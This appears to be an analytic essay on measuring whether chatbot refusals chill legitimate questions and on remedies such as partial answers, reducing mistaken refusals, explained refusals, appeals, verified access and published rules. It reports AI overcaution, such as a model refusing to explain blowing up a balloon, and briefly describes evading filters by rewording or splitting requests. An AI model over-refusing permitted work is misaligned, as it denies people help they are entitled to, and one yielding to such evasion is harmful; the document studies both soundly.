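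Suppose 20% of users return after an answer, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 18%. A common rule of thumb is

*users per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

where p is the usual return rate and d is the difference to detect. This gives 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02², or 6,400 users per group. (A more exact formula gives about 6,040.) The rule assumes 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, a study of this size has an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level of significance.

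If the chatbot refuses only 15% of first requests, the groups will be unequal in size, and the study will need about 3,800 users whose first request was refused and 21,300 whose first request was answered. Detecting a fall half as large, from 20% to 19%, takes four times as many people. A large provider could run either study.

The main rival explanation, which Kireyev had to consider, is that the model reacted to a phrase the researchers overlooked, so the refusals were not due to chance. A randomised experiment would solve this problem, but Kireyev points out that it would normally mean deliberately answering risky requests that the company would refuse under its policy.

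The company could randomise refusals without answering more borderline requests by having the chatbot write two replies to each one. If one reply is a refusal and the other an answer, the company would pick at random which to show. Users would get refusals as often as before, and assignment to the refused and answered groups would be random. With a refusal rate of 15%, about a quarter of requests would produce one reply of each kind, so the company would need roughly 50,000 first requests to fill both groups.

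The drawback is that the company would knowingly withhold an answer it had already written. That seems tolerable when the user wants a gangster story but much less so when the user is a patient in pain, so the experiment would best suit low-stakes topics.

### Compare topics before and after a filter change

When a company tightens or loosens a filter, researchers can compare how the number of questions changes on the affected topic and on similar topics that the filter doesn't cover. This is the difference-in-differences method from the surveillance studies. It requires daily counts by topic and the date the filter changed.

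The timing of a drop in requests can help identify its cause. If the company tightens a filter without announcing it, users can't react until they meet refusals or hear about them, so a chilling effect should start small and grow over several weeks. A sharp drop on the first day would more likely come from a technical fault or a change in how the company counts requests. If the company later loosens the filter, any recovery should also be slow.

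Researchers should count the people who start a conversation on the topic rather than the messages they send, because retries and lost follow-up questions would distort a message count.

The biggest danger is that something else changed at the same time as the filter. The August 2026 complaints about Gemini, for example, concerned quotas and errors as well as filters. Usage also varies by day of the week. In Anthropic's June data, personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more medical questions and requests for emotional support. If a company tightened its medical filter on a Monday, medical questions would fall that day even if the filter deterred no one.

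The comparison can also miss a real effect. If refusals about opioids annoy a nurse so much that she stops using the chatbot, her questions about diets disappear too. Questions about the sensitive topic and the control topic then both decline, so the difference between them shrinks.

Outsiders can do part of this work. AI Watchman can date an unannounced change to within about two weeks if the change affects the pages it tests. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study conversations from before and after a model release. METR was measuring how much time programmers saved, but a similar sample taken around a filter change could show whether people began to ask different questions.

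### Compare new and experienced users

If refusals teach people to avoid a topic, experienced users should ask about it less than they did when they were new. To test this, a provider needs every user's sign-up date and questions, sorted by topic, including for users who later left.

The main difficulty is accounting for people who have stopped using a service. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. In Claude's own judgement, the longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, and about 3 points more likely when both groups brought the same kind of task. Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, but it also warns of survivorship bias, because it can't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since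 stopped.

Departures alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half bring questions that succeed 90% of the time, and half bring questions that succeed 60% of the time, so the average is 75%. If half of the less successful group leaves, the average among those who remain rises to 80%, even though nobody has learned anything.

A chilling effect could also raise the success rate, because users who learn which questions Claude refuses and stop asking them will have fewer failures. What looks like growing skill may partly be users avoiding those questions, although the same pattern could appear if early users have different jobs from later ones.

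It would be better to follow everyone who signed up in a given month and record zero requests for those who leave. Even then, a chilling effect might appear as slow growth in requests rather than a fall. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The study could not have detected people giving up a topic, because it counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that cannot fall. It also excluded banned users and those who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

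Fading curiosity could also explain any decline. Many newcomers probably ask a chatbot something outrageous to see what happens, then lose interest. Researchers would need to check whether the decline is steeper among people who were refused early on.

### Compare a chatbot with a search engine

People who don't ask a chatbot a question may still type it into a search engine. If questions about opioid doses make up a much smaller share of health questions on the chatbot than on the search engine, the chatbot's refusals may be deterring people from asking them. The comparison requires only the share of questions on each topic from both services, using the same topic categories.

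Unfortunately, people also use the services for different purposes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a comparison of usage data with an outside benchmark, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Presumably Claude is more useful for data analysis than for some of their other work, such as handling laboratory samples. A topic can therefore be over- or under-represented for reasons unrelated to moderation.

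Comparing many topics makes the evidence stronger. Suppose opioid doses account for 10 in every 10,000 health searches and 4 in every 10,000 health chats, while medicine storage accounts for 10 and 8. Relative to search, the chatbot gets 40% of the expected questions about doses and 80% of those about storage. If the shortfall grows steadily with the refusal rate across 50 topics, refusals become a more plausible cause. But nurses may prefer an official drug reference for doses because a mistake would be dangerous.

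Displacement distorts comparisons with a less restrictive chatbot, even though one seems a closer match than a search engine. Suppose two chatbots would each receive 1,000 questions about doses, but refusals drive 100 users, with one question each, from the strict one to the permissive one. The strict chatbot then receives 900 questions and the permissive one 1,100. The gap of 200 could be mistaken for questions that were never sent, although users still asked all 2,000.

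Studies after the Snowden disclosures suggest that chilling effects also reduce what people search for. If people avoid asking about abortion on both a search engine and an AI assistant, comparing traffic on the two will not reveal the missing requests.

### Tell people that a topic is allowed

A company could show a randomly chosen group of users a short notice saying that its chatbot answers questions about medicine doses. If people had been holding back because they expected a refusal, users who see the notice should ask more of these questions than users who don't. The company needs only to count the questions on the topic in each group.

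The notice itself might give users the idea of asking about doses. A third group should therefore get a notice that mentions the topic without granting permission, such as an announcement that answers about medicines have a new layout. The results would suggest a chilling effect only if people told that the topic is allowed asked more questions than this third group. The difference should also be larger among people who had met a refusal before.

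Different notices could help distinguish users who don't ask because they are afraid from those who think asking is pointless. One notice might say that the chatbot now answers such questions, and another that asking them never leads to a warning or a ban. Users who thought asking was pointless should respond to the first, while those afraid for their accounts should respond more to the second. Both notices would have to be true, because a user who trusted the first and then got a refusal would have good reason not to believe later ones.

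There may still have been a chilling effect even if nothing happens. Newsletters about foreign news sites did not get the Beijing students to visit the sites, but small payments did. The company could give another group a sample question to send with one tap, so they find out for themselves that the chatbot will answer.

This experiment needs many participants because ordinary users rarely ask sensitive questions. If 2% of users ask about doses in a month, detecting a rise to 2.2% takes about 78,000 people per group. Outside researchers could reduce the number by recruiting people who often need such answers. If 20% of hospice nurses ask in a normal month and a notice raises this to 30%, roughly 300 nurses per group would be enough. But the nurses would have to agree to share their chat histories, and those most afraid of being watched would probably decline.

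### Ask people what they held back

A diary is the most direct way to record unsent questions. Each evening for two weeks, participants could note any question they had considered asking a chatbot but didn't, why they didn't, and whether they had found the answer elsewhere. A chilling effect would show up as legitimate questions that participants withheld because they expected a refusal or feared a warning.

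Why people hold back questions matters as much as how often they do. The woman in Tennessee who kept her question about miscarriage to herself was protecting her privacy, and a diary study with no separate category for privacy would have wrongly counted her silence as an effect of moderation. Keeping a diary can also change behaviour. Someone who has to write down every question she avoids may decide to ask it after all, or start noticing passing thoughts she would otherwise have forgotten.

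People may also be unwilling to admit what they wanted to ask. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing which statements apply to them. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe". The other half see the same four plus "I avoided asking a chatbot about abortion because I thought it might flag me". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 1.80 and 2.05, the difference suggests that 25% of people avoided asking a chatbot about abortion for this reason.

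In a randomized response survey, each participant flips a coin in private, says yes if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but the overall rate can still be estimated. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 20%.

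Both methods give less precise estimates in exchange for this protection. With 2,000 participants, a direct question that 25% answer yes to has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin is about 4 points for randomized response with the figures above, and could be 9 for a list experiment if people's counts typically vary by about one statement. Few people would be ashamed to admit they have ever given up on a chatbot after a refusal, so that question probably doesn't need the extra protection. It is more useful for questions about drugs or abortion in places where an honest answer might feel risky.

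Surveys are more informative when researchers can compare the answers with behaviour. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of up to 20 Claude sessions each. The survey was about work, but the same method could test whether people who say they avoid a topic ask about it less. Anthropic's privacy terms for its interview studies also allow it to combine answers with usage summaries and to compare a person's answers across interviews.

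But that survey's sample would need to change. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which would remove many people who had lost interest after a refusal. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, which would be a serious weakness in a study of questions about pregnancy or abortion.

### Rule out other reasons for the silence

Even a well-run study of refusals that happen by chance would show only that people stopped bringing a topic to one chatbot. They might have asked elsewhere, had a bad purpose, or no longer needed an answer.

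Researchers have to see more than one service to detect displacement. They could recruit a panel of people who share their browsing history, then check whether a refused question soon appears in a search engine or another chatbot. Suppose 100 people never return to the chatbot after a refusal. If 60 of them search for the answer elsewhere within an hour, at most 40 have dropped the question. Some of those 40 may have phoned a pharmacist, so a brief follow-up survey would help identify them.

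Deterred misuse is harder to separate from deterred legitimate use, because nobody can inspect unsent requests. Researchers can instead compare what people ask after an answer with what they ask after a refusal. Suppose that out of every 100 people who got an answer, 20 return, 18 with legitimate questions and two with harmful ones. Of every 100 who got a refusal, 18 return, 17 with legitimate questions and one with a harmful one. Refusals then deterred two users per 100, only one of whom would have asked a legitimate question. To detect the smaller fall in legitimate users, from 18% to 17%, the study needs about 23,600 users per group. Group labels should be hidden from the people or software judging the questions, because they might otherwise rate questions that follow a refusal as more suspicious.

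Comparing how often users return after an answer and after a refusal can miss a chilling effect. A nurse who gets a complete answer about opioids may not need to ask again that month, while one who was refused still needs an answer and may come back for it. The two groups could then return equally often even though the refusal made people more reluctant to ask. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing subjects that people ask about repeatedly, such as the care of a chronic illness, and by tracking users for 90 days as well as 30.

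### When measurement scares people

To find out whether the nurse asked about opioids again, the company has to keep a record, tied to her account, that she once asked about them. Records like this are part of why some people hold back. If a newspaper reported that a chatbot company was tracking who asks about drugs or abortion, the study could make people stop asking, which is the behaviour it was meant to measure.

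The safeguards for current usage studies were designed for research that doesn't follow individual users over time. Anthropic (2026) gave three outside groups aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations each, without letting them read any chats. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. But each study used its own random sample and period, which makes it hard to combine information about the same person. Anthropic says in an appendix that it would reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported research that follows people over time. The appendix also covers only attackers who work from published data, while users may worry more about the company itself or a court order.

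Stronger privacy protection can make the data less useful. After the test, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users in each published group substantially. This should make individuals harder to identify, but more rare, sensitive topics will fall below the minimum. OpenAI adds random noise to its published figures, so that including or leaving out one message barely affects them. The noise hardly matters in a large category, but it could hide a small change in a rare one.

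A study of returning users could add the noise earlier, with the coin method from surveys. The nurse's phone would record whether she came back to the topic, then report "yes" half the time whatever she did and the truth the other half. Return rates of 20% and 18% would appear as 60% and 59%, so the study would need about 38,400 users per group, six times as many as before. A large provider would have enough users. However, this protects only the extra record created for the study, and the company would still have her original chats unless it deleted them.

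Asking users for permission to track them is fairer but biases the result, because the people most afraid of being tracked are the least likely to agree. A company could estimate the harm the tracking itself does by prominently telling a small random group about it and seeing whether they ask fewer sensitive questions. This test might also frighten some of them, so it should come before a large study and stop early if questions fall sharply.

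### Who could run these studies

| Study | Provider | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow users after a chance refusal | Yes | Only with logs from a provider or an app built on its model |
| Compare topics around a filter change | Yes | Partly, by combining audits with published usage data |
| Compare new and experienced users | Yes, if it kept data on people who left | Only with the provider's records |
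| Compare a chatbot with a search engine | Yes | Yes, but mostly for broad topics |
| Tell people that a topic is allowed | Yes | Yes, with volunteers |
| Use diaries and surveys | Yes | Yes, and people may be more candid |

A company that builds a tutoring or companionship app on someone else's model keeps its own users' conversations, so it could follow users after chance refusals without help from the model's maker. Kireyev puts the cost of labelling refusals in such logs at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, which a small company could afford. However, the app's users might not behave like those of a general chatbot.

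Outside researchers still can't do the same with Claude. In Anthropic's pilot, a group at the University of Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. The aggregated data could show what happened within a conversation, but not whether the same person avoided the subject a month later.

Combining three of these studies would provide the most convincing evidence. A provider would randomise refusals on low-stakes topics by choosing between two replies, then count how many users returned. A smaller group of consenting users would share their browsing history and keep diaries, to show how many of those who didn't return had found an answer elsewhere. Finally, the provider would tell a random subset of the refused users that the topic was allowed. If refusals reduced returns, few of the missing questions turned up elsewhere, and the notice brought people back,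 displacement and loss of interest would be poor explanations.

Outside researchers should choose the topics and the main comparison before anyone sees the results, because a company has an interest in finding that its refusals do little harm. Anthropic's pilot is a workable precedent, since its contracts let the outside groups publish unflattering findings. People who have never been refused should also keep diaries, since some of them may be holding back because of what a colleague told them.

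## What could reduce the effect without weakening safeguards?

Nobody has yet shown that any change to a chatbot leads users to ask the questions they had been withholding. Researchers have tested several remedies, but they have mostly measured how people rate replies or how models behave, not what people ask afterward. The remedies also suit different reasons for not asking. More useful answers and fewer mistaken refusals help people who think asking is futile, while a right of appeal or a promise that a refusal carries no penalty is meant for people who are afraid to ask.

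### Partial answers

A chatbot can often give general information and leave out the details that would make an answer dangerous. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared this approach with four others: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, and a full answer. They had 480 Americans rate eight replies each. Participants imagined a motive for each question; for example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book, or might want to turn the jokes into insults.

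Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. The last of these measures is the closest to a chilling effect, but it is a stated intention, based on a prewritten reply to a question the participant hadn't come up with.

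The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants still rated them as more transparent than open refusals, so a reply can seem candid while hiding more. Participants also saw each kind of refusal only once, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Regular users may notice, like the woman Tang and colleagues interviewed who had learned to spot disguised refusals. A hospice nurse who asks for a maximum dose and gets three paragraphs without a number may wrongly conclude that the chatbot doesn't have the figure, and stop asking.

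A partial answer can instead be open about what it leaves out. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe in detail. During training, each reply to a sensitive prompt earns

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the partial answer. The helpfulness score also gives credit for clear reasons and useful alternatives.

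Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a question about the electrical set-up for igniting fireworks. OpenAI's older model o3 answered a dry, technical version in full but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious version asking for the same facts. When given the dry version, GPT-5 listed the kinds of detail it would not provide, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

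On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, models trained this way gave more helpful replies than models trained to refuse, and safer replies when the user's purpose was unclear. Yuan and colleagues graded the replies but did not observe what users did next.

The fireworks example also shows a drawback. A licensed technician would have got the figures from o3 but has to look them up after asking GPT-5. For some questions, removing the risky part leaves nothing useful. The nurse, for example, wants one number, and general advice about pain relief doesn't provide it.

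Partial answers can also fail as a safeguard. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biology prompts, reports that partial answers range from harmless redirection to a "full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer". A company would therefore have to check what its partial answers contain before treating them as safe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method, which keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would give the nurse less information than a good partial answer, but she would know that the model had refused and why.

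### Fewer mistaken refusals

The most direct remedy for futility is to refuse fewer harmless requests, and some over-refusal may come from how developers write training examples. In a typical example, the response to a harmful request opens with a stock apology and then gives a reason for refusing. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained small open models on examples with the apology, the reason, or both, and tested them on harmless questions that sound alarming. One model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

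The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the share of requests the model answered in two separate tests.

| Training examples contained | Harmless questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Kim and Kim think the stock apology teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the question. Removing it roughly halved mistaken refusals in one test and cut them by about a third in the other. Harmful answers also rose slightly, which a company might accept for insults but not for biological weapons. The experiment used only 256 safety examples, and companies train their much larger models more elaborately, so the gains may not carry over.

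A model trained on reasons alone may also be harder to understand when it makes a mistake. In one of Kim and Kim's examples, its reply to a harmful request begins by calling the act illegal and dangerous but never says that it won't help. A nurse who got such a reply by mistake would have to work out from the lecture that the model was refusing.

Better training can't by itself bring back people who have already given up on a topic. A company that fixes its filter may also need to prompt those users to try again, for example with a one-tap sample question.

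### Reasons and tone

When a chatbot must refuse, better wording might reduce the harm. According to Nahar and colleagues, an early study of this by Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), *As an AI language model, I cannot*, found that people considered brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less appropriate than informative ones.

When current models refuse a request, they usually give a moral reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% appealed to ethics, for instance by calling the request harmful or illegal. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of refusals from those released by early 2026.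 Even for suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong.

Li and colleagues argue that refusing on ethical grounds blames the user, whereas citing policy puts the responsibility on the company. A nurse who has asked a routine question might well feel accused if the chatbot cites ethics. But citing policy is also risky, because it reminds her that the company enforces rules and could close her account. The chatbot could instead cite its uncertainty, for example by telling her that it left out the dose because it can't confirm the question is about patient care. Nobody has tested which of these explanations makes people most willing to ask again. Li and colleagues studied only the models' text, and all their prompts were unsafe, so they can't show how chatbots word refusals of innocent questions.

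The experiment by Nahar and colleagues suggests that explaining refusals has limited benefit. When two of 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to a still low 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. There were only two stock reasons, too little information and conflicting information, so participants with four refusals read each one twice. They may have tired of the repetition rather than the refusals. Either way, a company that refuses often can't expect stock explanations to fix users' dissatisfaction.

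A reason also has to be true, or it will mislead users as GPT-4.1's excuse about long articles could.

Another option is to make refusals warmer, at least for people in distress. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to acknowledge the person, suggest a coping step, name a source of help and end on a hopeful note. An AI judge scored its refusals 28.1% higher than those of the same model with a one-line instruction. The comparison is partly circular, because the judge awarded points for naming outside help, which the instructions required. Real users may also disagree with the judge. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed was afraid of the crisis line that such a reply would probably recommend.

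All of these studies measured opinions or text. The nearest evidence about behaviour is still the Reddit study that linked explaining removals to fewer later removals.

### Notice and appeal

A right to learn about any penalty and contest it might reassure people who fear hidden penalties. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people such rights against many online services. Hosting services, which store what users give them, must explain a decision to remove a user's content or suspend an account. The explanation must state the facts behind the decision, the rule it relied on, whether software made it, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and may not let software alone decide the outcome. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body.

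The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and wrote these duties for services that carry what users post. A chatbot stores people's conversations, so it is arguably partly a hosting service, and a company that closes an account over forbidden prompts may owe the user an explanation. A refusal is different because the chatbot has declined to write something itself, rather than taken down something the nurse supplied. The duty to hear complaints fits even less well, because it covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, and her chat is private.

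If a chatbot's search function were treated as a very large search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company would have to assess risks to freedom of expression and information, which could include over-refusal. It would still not have to tell individual users why it refused their questions. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI, but not to explain refusals. So in late 2026, a European nurse has at best a weak legal claim to an explanation when a chatbot refuses her question, though her claim is stronger if she loses her account.

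An appeal would be of little use for a single refused question, because even a decision within a day would come too late for someone whose patient is in pain tonight. Appeals make more sense for bans and warnings, where a mistake can shut someone out for months. For ordinary refusals, a button to report a mistake would be quicker and could show the company where its filter fails, but people who have already stopped asking wouldn't use it.

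Even good notice could backfire. A message telling a nurse that software flagged her question and that an employee may review it would be honest, but it might frighten her if she had never thought about either possibility.

### Verified access for professionals

A chatbot could take users at their word about who they are. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adjusted their replies when a prompt included a motive, and often answered in full when the motive was innocent. A nurse can explain her motive in one sentence, but a poisoner can invent one just as easily, so companies can't rely on what users say about themselves where a wrong answer could be catastrophic.

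Verified access replaces the user's word with evidence, such as a professional licence or an employer's confirmation. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is an existing example. It especially suits security researchers and biologists, because they meet refusals constantly and often belong to institutions that can vouch for them. Verification also helps when the right answer depends on who is asking.

Whether it is worth applying for a less restricted version of a chatbot depends on how often someone would need it. Suppose the application takes a nurse 90 minutes, and each answer saves nine minutes compared with phoning a pharmacist. The nurse breaks even after ten questions that the public version would have refused. A security researcher might ask that many on the first day, but a nurse who has one such question a month would need ten months to break even and might reasonably not bother.

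Some people can't qualify for professional access at all. A daughter caring for her dying father at home may need dosing information as urgently as a nurse does, but she has no licence to show. Students, retired doctors, self-taught security researchers and people whose national registers the company doesn't recognise would have similar trouble. A company with a separate route for professionals may also worry less about over-refusal in the public version, since its most vocal critics no longer use it.

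Verification can make fear worse, because it ties a person's legal name and employer to her most sensitive questions. The woman in Tennessee who chose not to ask Copilot a question about miscarriage would have been very unlikely to upload identification to ask it. Verification is also an incomplete safeguard, because a licence proves someone's occupation but not her intentions, and people can share or steal accounts.

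### Do published rules help people evade them?

Publishing the rules could help because honest users can't follow or predict a rule they don't know. Once they know it, they can keep asking about anything it allows, as the nurses in the earlier worked example did. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its Model Spec, arguing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that people need a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave.

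However, a detailed rule also shows people how to get round it. With the two fireworks questions, anyone who knew that o3 judged a request by how suspicious it sounded could have used the drier wording and got a full answer. People who favour secrecy can add that discovering a rule by trial and error leaves a trail of refused messages, which a company can detect, while reading a published rule leaves none.

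Defenders of publication can reply that secrecy mainly burdens honest users, who give up after a try or two, while determined evaders find the weak points anyway and share them. Whether this is right depends partly on who the evaders are. Publication gives little to a skilled group that can run thousands of tests, but it could help an impulsive amateur who would otherwise have stopped after the first refusal. No study described here has measured how many evaders of each kind there are.

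Publishing a rule about content may help evaders less than publishing a rule about wording, which they can get around by rephrasing. Safe completions, for example, are meant to withhold certain technical details however someone asks for them. An evader who had read the policy could still split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces.

Published rules may also do little to help honest users, because few people read them and a classifier can block a question that the rules allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have obvious answers and don't teach readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, which are the ones a nurse would need to look up. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the new edition also organises its guidance around five broad values,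 so that models can use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. Better judgement could mean fewer foolish refusals, but users may find it harder to predict than a list of rules. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in practice, so any change may be small.

A company could disclose part of how its moderation works, saying more about the consequences of a refusal than about what triggers one.

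| What the company discloses | Value to an honest user | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| The exact word or score that triggered the filter | High, since she can reword the question | High, for the same reason |
| What kind of detail the answer leaves out | High, since she knows to look elsewhere | Low, since he knows what he asked for |
| That ordinary questions about doses are allowed | High, if she had assumed otherwise | Low, since he could find out by asking |
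| Whether an employee will read the message | High, if she fears exposure and the answer is no | Moderate |
| That this refusal carries no penalty | High, if she fears for her account | Moderate, since he can keep trying |

The most promising disclosure for frightened users is that a refusal carries no penalty. But this has to be true, and a company that bans people for repeated violations can't say it without qualification. It could instead promise that refusals have no consequences until an account reaches a certain number in a month.

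Suppose the nurse asks 20 legitimate questions a month and the chatbot refuses 15% of them at random. Suppose also that an evader keeps rewording a dangerous request, and each version has a 10% chance of getting through.

| Refusals allowed before the company restricts the account | Chance that the nurse reaches the limit | Chance that the evader succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 17% | 41% |
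| 10 | About 1 in 4,000 | 65% |

With a limit of ten, the company could honestly tell almost every nurse that she has nothing to worry about, but most evaders would succeed before reaching it. A limit of three would stop more evaders but restrict most nurses. An evader can also open a second account, which makes any limit less effective than it appears from these figures.

The trade-off becomes much easier if the chatbot mistakenly refuses fewer requests. At a refusal rate of 5%, only about one nurse in 400 would reach a limit of five in a given month, compared with one in six at 15%. The evader's chances would stay the same if the company cut only mistaken refusals. Reducing over-refusal would therefore ease users' fear as well as their sense of futility, because the company could promise honest users more without giving evaders extra attempts.
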